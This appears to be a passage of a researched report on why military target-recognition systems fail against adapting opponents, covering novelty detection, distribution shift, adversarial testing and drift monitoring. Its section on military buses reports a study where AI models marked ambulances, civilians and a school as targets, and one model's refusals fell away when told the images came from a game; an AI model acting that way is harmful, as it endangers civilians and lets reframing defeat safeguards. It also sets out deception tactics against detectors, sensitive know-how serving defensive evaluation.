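Other scores measure distance. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, called features. Developers can average the features of all the training images in a class to get a typical example, or prototype. The novelty score of a new image is its distance from the nearest prototype.

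The threshold forces a choice between missing new objects and raising false alarms about familiar ones. Suppose a region contains 990 familiar vehicles and ten of a new type. If the threshold lets 90% of the familiar vehicles pass, the software wrongly flags the other 99. If it also flags seven of the new vehicles, analysts receive 106 alerts, only seven of them correct. A threshold that lets 99% of familiar vehicles pass would cut the false alarms to about ten, but the software might catch only three of the new vehicles.

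*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, reports the share of unknown signals that are accepted as known when the threshold keeps 90% of the known ones. In the vehicle example, this share is 30%. The paper notes that researchers pick this threshold after seeing the test results, while developers of a fielded system have to set theirs beforehand, using known signals from the original setting. If a new receiver or a change of season then raises all novelty scores, the fixed threshold may reject far more than 10% of familiar objects.

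Researchers therefore often use AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen new object has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance.

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The researchers took six existing image models, left them unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. Each classifier learned two of the three ship types and was then tested on all three. The researchers did this with two collections of images, a sharp one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and a coarse one of about 20 metres. The table gives the best AUROC among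 the six models.

| Kind of ship left out | Images | Softmax confidence | Distance from nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Sharp | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Fishing | Sharp | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| Tanker | Sharp | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Cargo | Coarse | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing | Coarse | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | Coarse | 58.4% | 48.0% |

In three of the six cases, softmax confidence did worse than chance: the classifiers tended to assign higher confidence to ships they had not been trained on than to familiar ones. Distance worked better overall, but its results for the same kind of ship ranged from good to useless. In the coarse images, a 200-metre tanker is only about ten pixels long and may look like a cargo ship. A third method, which repeats the classification with random parts of the classifier switched off and measures how much the answers vary, stayed close to chance (50%) throughout.

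Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The best model differed from row to row, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew which ships were new. Developers waiting for an opponent's next ship can't choose their model that way.

Accuracy on familiar ships didn't predict how well a method detected unfamiliar ones either. When cargo ships were the unfamiliar class in the sharp images, the best classifier named the other two kinds correctly 97% of the time, but no method separated the cargo ships from them well. Awais and colleagues think this happens when a new class has features close to those of the known classes, even if the known classes are well separated from each other.

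Several research groups have added an "unknown" output to military classifiers. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* adapts a method that replaces softmax and moves part of the probability to an extra "unknown" class when an image is far from typical examples. The paper uses radar images of ten military vehicles. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) adds a similar ability to existing target recognition software, which then outperformed many other open-set methods on a collection of military images.

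Another approach is to train the network on unfamiliar objects too. Inkawhich (2021), in *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, trained radar classifiers to answer confidently on known vehicles and to spread their probabilities evenly across the known classes when shown a varied set of other images. These classifiers could reliably reject even unfamiliar vehicles that closely resembled known ones. But developers have to choose the other images, and an opponent's next vehicle may look like none of them.

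### Why no method works for every novelty

Theory partly explains these mixed results. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect novelties in general from known examples alone. A method counts as learning only if, as the number of training images grows, its error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold for every combination of known objects and novelties under consideration.

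One obstacle is that an old launcher and a new one can produce the same image. The best answer then depends partly on how common the new ones are. The training set contains only old launchers, so it has no information about that, however large it gets.

Detection can fail even without any overlap. Suppose the old launcher has 10,000 equally common appearances, counting every combination of paint, netting, lighting and background, and the developers have 5,000 random images of it. The chance that a particular appearance is missing from the training set is

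(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

If the software flags every appearance it has no example of, it will wrongly flag about 61% of old launchers. To reduce that error, it has to accept some appearances that weren't in the training set, and the opponent's new launcher may have one of them. The software can't learn from the training images which ones are safe to accept.

In this small example, the developers could solve the problem by collecting more images. The impossibility theorem covers models of limited flexibility facing infinitely many possible appearances, where no number of images is enough. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^39,456 forms. A longer version of the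 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the results to AUROC, so the problem remains even when no threshold has to be chosen.

The theorem leaves room for novelty detection to succeed, but only under an assumption about what the novelties look like. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between known and novel objects isn't enough, even if the number of images required may vary from case to case. It also identifies conditions that are enough, such as every novelty lying more than some fixed distance τ from every known object.

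Under that condition, the software can follow a simple rule of accepting an image if it lies within τ of a training example and flagging it otherwise. It never accepts a novelty, because by assumption no novelty is that close to a known object. As the developers add examples, the accepted region grows until it covers nearly all the known objects, so false alarms become rare.

The assumption that new equipment will look unlike known equipment is reasonable when a launcher classifier receives a picture of a ship. It is much less safe against an opponent, who decides how much a new launcher differs from the old one and may reuse the same chassis just to save money. The difference must also show up in the network's features. If the network never learned to measure length, a much longer missile may barely change those features.

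### Have general-purpose models changed this?

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for whatever a user describes in a written prompt. Neither depends on a short list of classes, so a vision-language model can describe an unfamiliar vehicle as "tracked, with two long tubes, type unknown". These models have also learned from enormous collections of pictures, so fewer types of equipment are new to them.

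The best recognition models are now very good at naming things in ordinary pictures. In Roboflow's *Visual Identification Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, 13 of 73 models scored at least 95%. The test has only 32 samples, so these models made at most one mistake each.

Military equipment has proved harder for small models. Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, recorded 55 short clips from the video game Battlefield 6 to imitate drone footage. They gave Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, the prompt "military tank", and it marked lighter infantry fighting vehicles, supply trucks, excavators and burnt-out wrecks as well as tanks. The researchers chose only clips in which it marked something, so the experiment doesn't show how many tanks it would miss.

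Four vision-language models small enough to run on a laptop then checked the detector's results. On 15 clips of trucks, excavators and similar vehicles, two models correctly classified every one as not a tank, and the other two did so for 93% and 80% of the clips. The models were less accurate at telling tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, scoring between 55% and 90% on 20 clips, where guessing would give 50%. These samples are so small that a model that gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99%.

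Barkley and colleagues call their method zero-shot, meaning that they gave the models no labelled examples for the task. The models may still have seen such vehicles in training, because the clips showed well-known ones such as the American M1 Abrams tank, and the web is full of photographs of it. A secret launcher isn't on the web, so broad training can't supply its name.

Views from above add another difficulty. MBZUAI's *Satellites are speaking a visual language that today's AI doesn't quite get* (October 2025) introduced a benchmark of satellite images on which general-purpose models started guessing when they had to tell ships apart or count damaged buildings. Several generations of models have come out since then, and newer ones may well do better.

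Radar images look even less like ordinary photographs. In early trials, Shaya found that features from CLIP, an older model that links pictures with text, worked far worse on radar images of military vehicles than networks trained for the task. A version of CLIP made for radar also fell well short of those networks. A different model, trained on about 180,000 radar images, recognised 16.8% of vehicles in new surroundings, compared with 22.8% for a network first trained on photographs.

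*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trains a vision-language model on radar images of military vehicles. The training images show the vehicles from an angle of 17 degrees, and the test images show the same vehicles, with the same serial numbers, from 15 degrees. A good score on this test would not show how the model handles a type of vehicle it has never seen.

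Written descriptions can help a system recognize new equipment once somebody knows what it looks like. *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) applies this approach to newly released cars. One model describes the car in a picture, the software looks for similar entries in a database of written descriptions, and a language model uses those entries to name the car. This improved recognition by nearly 20% over CLIP, and adding a new car requires a paragraph of text instead of large-scale retraining. An intelligence agency could do the same for a launcher that its analysts have already found and described.

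General-purpose models therefore no longer have to give every object a name from a short list, and they make familiar equipment easier to find without special training. None of these military experiments used a weapon that first appeared after the model was trained, so they don't show how often a leading model would label such a weapon as unknown.

### Military buses and school buses

A system that recognises more unfamiliar vehicles may also attack the wrong ones. Ukrainian drones were hunting for targets on roads that military and civilian vehicles shared. De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers who train software on military buses wouldn't want it to extend detection to school buses, and he argued for keeping the list of possible targets tightly limited.

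Suppose such a road carries 20 military buses in new paint and 400 civilian buses. A narrow detector finds half of the military buses and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, so it flags 10 military buses and 4 civilian ones. A broader detector finds 90% of the military buses but wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, so it flags 18 military buses and 20 civilian ones. The broader detector finds eight more military buses, but it also flags 16 more civilian ones, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

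General-purpose models have made errors of this kind. In late 2026 the American evaluation firm Vals AI asked 14 models to mark military targets in about 200 simulated drone views and in satellite images of Minab, a city in southern Iran. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. The model also marked a school in Minab as a military target in 69% of responses. American missiles had reportedly hit the school in February, killing more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren.

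Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the school stands beside a military compound, but that a wall had separated the two for years and one of the images showed children in the school's playground. The compound may have influenced the model's answer, much as the ground influenced Shaya's radar network, but the news reports don't establish the cause.

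OpenAI's three models never marked the school. They may have recognized it better, but refusals may also have played a part. When asked plainly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked a target in 6% of the drone tests, and in 92% when the researchers told it the images came from a game. The study therefore measured willingness to mark targets as well as recognition. Vals AI says the study doesn't measure accuracy in combat, and UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that it covered commercial models, not any special versions for armed forces.

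Armed forces already use such models for this work. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that large language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that adoption has far outpaced testing for real-world risks.

How broad a system should be depends on how its reports are used. If an analyst checks each report, a wrongly flagged bus wastes a few minutes, and a report of "unknown vehicle" is a reason to look more closely. If a drone attacks what it recognises, wrongly flagging a bus can kill the passengers, so the safe response to an unknown vehicle is to fly on. But the drone will then also spare a military truck that painted stripes have made unrecognisable.

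## Why can a test set not anticipate the change?

Before fielding a drone that attacks trucks, developers measure how often its software recognises trucks. If they do this before the first zebra-striped truck appears, the figure may be right for plain trucks but doesn't apply to striped ones.

### What a test score covers

A test score estimates how often a system will make errors on inputs from the same distribution as the test set. For the launcher detector, 1,000 test images gave a recall of 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the opponent again repaints 60% of its launchers, this time in a more effective scheme, and the detector finds only 20% of those, overall recall falls to 50% (0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20%).

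A much larger test would not guard against this, because it would still estimate accuracy only on the old paint. Testing on 100,000 images, a hundred times as many, would make the estimate ten times as precise and shrink the margin of error to 0.14 percentage points. The fall from 95% to 50% is more than 300 times that margin, and developers could not predict it from the larger test.

A test set from the same collection as the training set can also hide existing weaknesses. Shaya trained and tested networks on radar images with the vehicle blanked out. On MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle, the network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time from a narrow frame of ground, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer *ATRNet-STAR* collection, which has 40 civilian types, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for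 guessing.

With the vehicles visible, the scores were 99.1% and 90.8%, but a network could get much of either score by learning the ground rather than the vehicles. Shaya also tried a network first trained on other radar images. It did 6 points better on the background alone, which Shaya takes as a sign that it relies more on the ground. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference, because both networks scored 99.1% on the full MSTAR images.

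### The stationarity assumption

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explain that ordinary testing assumes the data are stationary, meaning that later inputs follow the same distribution as the collected ones. Developers divide one body of data into training and test sets, sometimes several times over, as Cannaday and colleagues did with their five parts. The result is a good guide to performance in use only if the assumption holds, and an opponent who adapts breaks it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli conclude that developers can't use this method to judge how a system will perform under attack.

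Researchers simulated attacks on a system that checks people's identity by face and fingerprint, using comparison scores from 517 people. A designer might choose a setting at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and, according to the ordinary test, only 0.1% of impostors. But the impostors in that test are other people using their own faces and fingers. The system accepted 10% of simulated impostors who had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

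The researchers acknowledge that assuming perfect copies is pessimistic, and real forgers would probably make worse ones. Still, many people believed that an attacker would have to fake both the face and the fingerprint, and the 0.1% figure gave the designer no reason to doubt it.

### Frequencies, appearances and classes

Let y be the class of an object and x its image. The data that reach a system depend on how common each class is, p(y), and on what its members look like, p(x|y):

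p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

An opponent can change p(y) by hiding its launchers. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, and the detector finds 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. In a million images, it finds 950 launchers and raises 9,990 false alarms, so 8.7% of its reports are correct. If the opponent moves nine-tenths of its launchers into sheds, only 0.9% of the reports are correct. The detector's recall on the launchers still in view and its false alarm rate still match the developers' measurements, but analysts now have to check more than 100 reports for each launcher they find.

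A change in how common each class is can also make test scores misleading. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) divides emails into eight yearly test sets, in which the share of spam varies from 20.7% to 39.4%. A filter that marks every message as spam would get an F1 score of 34 in the year with the least spam and 57 in the year with the most.

To change p(x|y), the opponent alters the launchers themselves. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe the appearance of a class as a mixture of altered and unaltered examples. If the opponent alters a share a of its launchers, then

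p(x | launcher) = (1 − a) × p_old(x | launcher) + a × p_new(x | launcher)

and recall is a mixture too:

recall = (1 − a) × r_old + a × r_new

The test measures r_old, which is 95%. The opponent later chooses a, and r_new depends on the change it makes. Without limits on a and r_new, a test score of 95% is compatible with any recall from zero to 100%.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli keep the same two classes throughout, legitimate and malicious. An opponent can also add a class by fielding a new type of vehicle, which a closed-set classifier always names wrongly. If the new type makes up a share n of the vehicles, and nothing else changes,

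accuracy = (1 − n) × old accuracy

A classifier with 95% accuracy on the old types drops to 85.5% when one vehicle in ten is new. This loss may matter more than its size suggests, because the new vehicles may be the ones commanders most need to know about.

### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after the data change. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

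error on new images ≤ error on old images + d/2 + λ

The term d measures how much the change in the images could affect models of a given type. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of models, is d/2. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the old images and error on the new ones that any single model of that type can achieve.

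Suppose the test error is 5%. The two models whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old and new images disagree on 2% of the old ones and 32% of the new ones, so d/2 is 30 percentage points. The best single model misclassifies 2% of the old images and 3% of the new ones, so λ is 5 points. The error on new images is then at most 5 + 30 + 5 = 40%, and it could be much lower.

Before fielding, developers can measure only the first of the three terms, because the other two require pictures of the new paint, which the opponent may not have bought yet. To estimate d, developers can train a model to tell old images from new ones, and the better it does, the larger d is. The pictures don't need labels for this, but they do for estimating λ.

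Ben-David and colleagues had easier cases in mind, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user's email. People broadly agree on what spam is, so some model should work for both users and λ should be small. Convincing decoys can make λ large, because no model can correctly label both the launchers in the old images and identical-looking decoys in the new ones.

Having the new images wouldn't be enough to work out the accuracy either. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without assumptions about the kind of shift, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and unlimited unlabelled images from the new one.

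A small invented example shows why. A crude detector calls every long vehicle a launcher. In the test set, half the vehicles are launchers and half are lorries, and 90% of the launchers but only 30% of the lorries look long. The detector is therefore right 80% of the time. Later, the share of vehicles that look long rises from 60% to 84%, which has at least two possible explanations:

| What happened | What stayed the same | Accuracy now |
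|---|---|---|
| The opponent deployed more launchers, which now make up 90% of vehicles | How often each kind looks long | 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 88% |
| Long vehicles of both kinds became more common | 75% of long vehicles are launchers, and 87.5% of short ones are lorries | 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77% |

These are a label shift and a covariate shift. The images are the same in both cases, but the detector has improved in one and got worse in the other. Telling them apart requires ground truth about some of the vehicles.

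### The opponent moves after the test

The opponent can choose its change after developers have tested and fielded the system. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who picks inputs after training will have something to exploit as long as the model and human perception differ on some images.

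The opponent may not need a new disguise. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 test launchers stood in the open and 40 stood under trees. The detector missed 14 of those in the open and 36 of those under trees, 50 in all, so its recall was 95%. If the opponent now parks every launcher under trees, recall falls to about 10%. The weakness was already in the test results, but it barely affected the average because few of the launchers stood under trees. Developers who report recall separately for each setting would see this weakness.

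The opponent may also choose a change in response to the particular model in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the survey that writes the later distribution as D(θ), distinguishes a model's error on the original data from its performative risk, which is its error on the data that appear once it is in use. An ordinary test measures error on the original data, and a model that beats another on that test may have a higher performative risk.

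Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained each of eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000. All eight performed very similarly. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter and could add or disguise words in every spam message. Changing 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, let all the spam through. Before that point, the filters' performance declined at very different rates, and one filter did clearly better than the other seven throughout. A designer with only the ordinary test results would have had no reason to choose it.

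Keeping the test set secret doesn't help, because an opponent can paint a truck without seeing the test images. Having an independent laboratory run the test doesn't help either if the laboratory only draws more images from the same collection.

### Collecting more variety

Developers can photograph launchers in more conditions before they field the system. *ATRNet-STAR* shows that this is useful but slow. Its radar images cover 40 vehicle types from four main viewing angles and in five kinds of scene, and took nearly two years to collect. Methods that had reached almost 99% on MSTAR did poorly when the training and test images came from different angles or scenes, a weakness that testing on MSTAR had missed for years. On the official test with new scenes, the published scores for comparable networks range from 12.9% to 33.6%, according to Shaya.

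But the number of combinations grows quickly. Forty types, four angles and five scenes make 800 combinations. Ten paint schemes raise this to 8,000, and photographing each vehicle with and without a net raises it to 16,000. At 100 images per combination, developers would need 1.6 million images. Shaya counts about 97,000 separate images in the *ATRNet-STAR* release that the study used, because the official total of 194,324 counts each one twice, once in each format.

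In Shaya's tests, training networks on images from more angles did not help them recognize vehicles from a new angle, and could reduce accuracy. Shaya gave networks 230 images of each vehicle type, taken from one, two or three angles, and tested them 15 degrees from the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, but one whose training images were split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%.

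In these trials, training on an angle close to the test angle helped more than training on many angles. Shaya cautions that extra angles might help if they came with much more data. The result suggests that developers should collect images close to the changes they expect. That should force the opponent to try changes they don't expect, but developers can't photograph a scheme that nobody has thought of.

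### Leaving out known types

Another approach is to treat something known as if it were new, as Shaya did with ten vehicle types at a time. Face recognition researchers do this with the tricks people use to fool these systems. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) introduced a dataset of 968 videos showing 13 kinds of trick, including masks, makeup and printed photographs. Developers train a detector on 12 kinds, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each kind has been held out once.

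Testing a detector on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on is a better test of surprise than a random split, but the results vary widely between attacks. Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a detector on real faces only and tested it against 14 kinds of fake, one at a time. The average error was 18.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The error was 1.5% against mannequins and 40.5% against novelty glasses.

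A detector with a lower average error was not better against every fake. One older method had a higher average error, 27.1%, but its error on makeup meant to hide a person's identity was only 20.0%, compared with 38.1% for the detector with the lower average. In Shaya's radar experiment, accuracy on the missing types averaged 9.0% at the widest angle gap, but individual runs ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending mostly on which ten types were missing.

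Statistics can limit the risk of a surprise from a new kind of fake if it comes from the same pool as the earlier kinds. If the fifteenth kind were drawn at random from the pool that supplied the other 14, the chance that it would be the hardest of all would be 1/15, or about 7%. Collecting more videos of the 14 known kinds wouldn't lower that chance, because it depends on the number of kinds.

A real attacker doesn't choose at random. Someone who knew the results would wear the novelty glasses, so the expected error would be 40.5%, not 18.9%. Someone else might invent a fifteenth fake because the detector catches the other 14, and then the 1/15 figure would no longer apply. Leaving out known types gives developers a rough idea of how much damage a new type can do, but not an upper limit.

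### Simulating the opponent

Biggio, Fumera and Roli recommend that designers simulate plausible attacks before fielding a system. They found the weakness to copied fingerprints and identified the most robust spam filter this way. In a companion work, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the data will change. They still favour simulation because it removes the easy weaknesses and forces the opponent to spend more time, skill and money on finding others. They concede that it doesn't account for aspects of the opponent that are unknown or that change.

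*Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that if developers knew D(θ) well enough to simulate it efficiently, they could simulate as many rounds as they liked and train a nearly optimal model without fielding anything. To do this for launchers, they would need to know how the opponent would respond to every detector they might build.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured what happens when the real attack differs from the simulated one. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which an attacker had slightly changed every pixel, then tested them against six other attacks, including warping the picture and adding computed patterns of fog or snow. In the two right-hand columns of the table, a score of 100 means that a classifier did as well as the best ones trained specifically against the attack being tested.

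| Training against the simulated attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against the same attack | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Strong | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the classifier's score against attacks that were absent from its training. Stronger training improved the score against the simulated attack but lowered the scores against other attacks and on ordinary pictures. Kang and colleagues did somewhat better by simulating a different attack, which raised the average score against the six others to 50.7 at best. That is still only about half of what training against the attack actually used would achieve. The classifiers are seven years old, but *Learning to Verify* (2026) repeats the warning that this kind of training may protect less well against attacks that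 differ from the simulated one.

A simulated opponent can also be too weak. Ge and colleagues found that attackers succeeded significantly more often when they practised on several substitute models at once and discarded any attempt that failed on other substitutes. A designer who simulated only the simpler attacker would overestimate the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests that use attacks not adapted to the system "of very limited utility".

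A simulated opponent with unlimited freedom causes the opposite problem. It may "disguise" a launcher by removing its wheels, and developers then waste effort defending against a vehicle that can't move. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* therefore keeps its simulated spammer's altered messages close to real ones. Developers of a launcher detector would have to know enough about launchers to set similar limits.

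### When the opponent has few options

A reasonable objection is that real opponents can't change their equipment however they like. A launcher has to carry a missile of a certain length and weight, and fit on roads and under bridges. Biggio, Fumera and Roli build such limits into their model, in which an attacker can't change linked features independently or disguise something in a way that stops it working.

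The distance that a simple radar has to cover sets a minimum interval between its pulses, even in its wartime reserve modes. Developers can test a signal classifier on every pulse interval that the radar's job permits, including those it has never used in peacetime.

The time and bandwidth that a change requires also limit opponents' options. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into pictures to get past filters that read only words. Filter designers responded with software that read text in images, and spammers then blurred and speckled the pictures. The volume of such spam later fell, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues say the reason is debatable. The filters may have helped, but the pictures also took longer to make and needed more bandwidth to send. To imitate ordinary photographs, spammers would have had to add colours and details, which would have made the files larger still.

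Where the options are few, a test can cover most of them. Suppose engineers conclude that an opponent can afford eight kinds of change to its launchers, and no more than two at once. Counting the unaltered launcher, that makes

1 + 8 + 28 = 37

combinations. With 400 images of each, the test needs 14,800 images, which is a manageable number. If the lowest recall among the 37 is 80%, developers can expect roughly that much or better, whichever combination the opponent picks. They no longer have to assume that the data will stay the same, only that their list is complete and that their test images resemble the real thing. Other engineers can check both assumptions.

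The method soon becomes impractical as the list of possible changes grows. With 20 changes and up to four at once, there are 6,196 combinations, and the test needs about 2.5 million images. Some of these images may also be hard to get. Developers can photograph their own trucks with nets hung on them, but they may not have a foreign launcher to photograph. They can use computer-generated images instead, but Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that detectors trained on such images did clearly worse on real photographs.

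Even a short list of possible changes can omit the one the opponent chooses. Calutrons were a known way to enrich uranium in the 1980s, but Western analysts didn't expect any country to accept their costs, and Iraq did. Developers who drop expensive changes from their list are relying on their own judgment of what is worth paying for, and the opponent may judge differently.

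## How would the users notice that the system has stopped working?

Analysts can reject a false alarm when they open the flagged picture, but when the system misses a launcher, it flags no picture for them to check and logs nothing. In the imagined operation that frames their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues assume people review only the software's positive detections. They judge that changes that cause misses put defenders at a disadvantage, because opponents design those changes to go unnoticed.

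Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't help users notice that the system has stopped working. Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times spoke with leaves the final decision to a human operator. The operator can reject a strike on a civilian bus that the software flagged by mistake, but may never learn that the software missed a military truck.

### Fewer launchers or more misses?

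The number of correct detections is the number of launchers in view multiplied by recall. In the first repainting example, the number of launchers the detector reported fell from 950 to 560. That drop is consistent with 1,000 launchers at 56% recall or about 589 launchers at the old recall of 95% (560 / 0.95). Analysts who trust the test score will conclude that some 400 launchers have left.

Checking the reports won't show whether the detector is missing launchers or there are fewer launchers to find. Suppose the detector raises 100 false alarms in each period. The share of correct reports falls from 90% (950 of 1,050) to 85% (560 of 660), and it would fall by the same amount if the missing launchers had left the area.

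A sudden drop in detections can still raise suspicion. Suppose 100 launchers are usually in view, the detector reports an average of 95 a week, and ordinary movement gives the count a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set at 75 would go off by chance about once a year. If the opponent repaints 60% of its launchers in a week, the count drops to about 56 and the alarm goes off. If it repaints 2% a week, the average count takes about 15 weeks to reach 75, although an unusually low count might trigger the alarm sooner.

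The opponent can also keep the count steady by leaving old equipment in view. Suppose it owns 200 launchers and normally keeps half of them in sheds. It repaints those 100 in a scheme that the detector recognises only 10% of the time, sends them out, and leaves the other 100 at their usual bases in the old paint. The detector now reports 105 launchers a week, 95 in the old paint and 10 in the new. That total looks normal, but the detector's recall has fallen to 52.5%.

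Users can't depend on the software's stated confidence either. Military Times quotes General Simpson as saying that the Air Force's experimental program was "confidently wrong." It remained 90% confident when it was right about 25% of the time.

A detector's average confidence can rise as the detector gets worse. Suppose it scores ten trucks at 0.9 and ten at 0.7, an average of 0.8. The opponent then paints stripes on the second ten, which lowers their scores to 0.5. If the detector reports only objects that score at least 0.6, its log now contains only the first ten trucks, with an average of 0.9. Developers can guard against this by also recording objects that score just below the threshold. A jump in their number would be an early warning, unless the paint lowers the scores so much that these objects aren't recorded either.

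### Inputs that look unfamiliar

A novelty score measures how much an image differs from the training examples, so it can flag an unfamiliar vehicle as soon as its picture arrives. No other signal is as quick, but the score works only if the change makes the image look unlike those examples. A launcher under a plain tarpaulin may look like an ordinary lorry and get a low score.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with voice recordings suggests that opponents may have to choose between doing more damage and avoiding detection. The crude methods that did the most damage also made the recordings clearly different from normal ones in a simple statistical plot, but the crafted attack was much harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defender with a large database of normal signals could use such differences to detect tampering.

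An opponent could also try to wear out the analysts who read the alerts. If it paints odd patterns on hundreds of supply lorries, the analysts may tire of checking them and raise the alert threshold before the new launcher appears.

### Statistical drift detection

Drift detection compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, often from the training set, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't need labels. One widely used measure, the population stability index, sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of values in each:

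index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if the shares are identical. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested the index and four other methods on census records, simulating 30 days of daily monitoring. With no drift, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days when there were 200.

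Sampling noise accounts for much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n records. That is 0.045 for 200 records but 0.18 for 50, just below Singh's alarm level of 0.2. The records also had 14 features, each of which could exceed that level.

Singh also shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years to test which methods would detect the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single feature, did best and raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised an alarm, whether or not there was drift. These rankings may not carry over to images. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) finds that studies of drift detectors use such different models, procedures and measures that their results are hard to compare.

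Changes to launchers are also hard to notice because launchers are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, repainting every launcher changes only 0.1% of the images, whereas a change of season alters nearly all of them. A monitor that checks the whole stream will therefore flag snowfall long before it flags repainted launchers. Developers could monitor only the objects that the detector reports, but that leaves out the launchers it misses.

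An alarm also doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shift may come from a fault in the data processing or from a change in the world, and that the two can affect a model differently. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far, so snow that leaves recall at 95% would not qualify.

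Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, compared eight monitors on data where accuracy was known to have fallen. They set each monitor to a false alarm rate of 10% and gave it 50 unlabelled inputs at a time. On newly collected everyday photographs, the monitors detected the drop in 4% to 83% of trials, depending on the monitor. On tissue slides from different hospitals, the range was 23% to 99%. One monitor based on a distance score detected the drop in 89% of trials with slides but only 4% with photographs, which is worse than raising alarms at random 10% of the time.

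Nguyen and colleagues' monitor had detection rates of 74% and 99%. It creates many slight variants of the model's last layer, finds the one that disagrees most with the original, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. It gave few false alarms on hospital records where accuracy had barely changed over time. But variants that learned from the same images can make the same mistake. If they all classify a repainted launcher as a lorry, the monitor won't raise an alarm.

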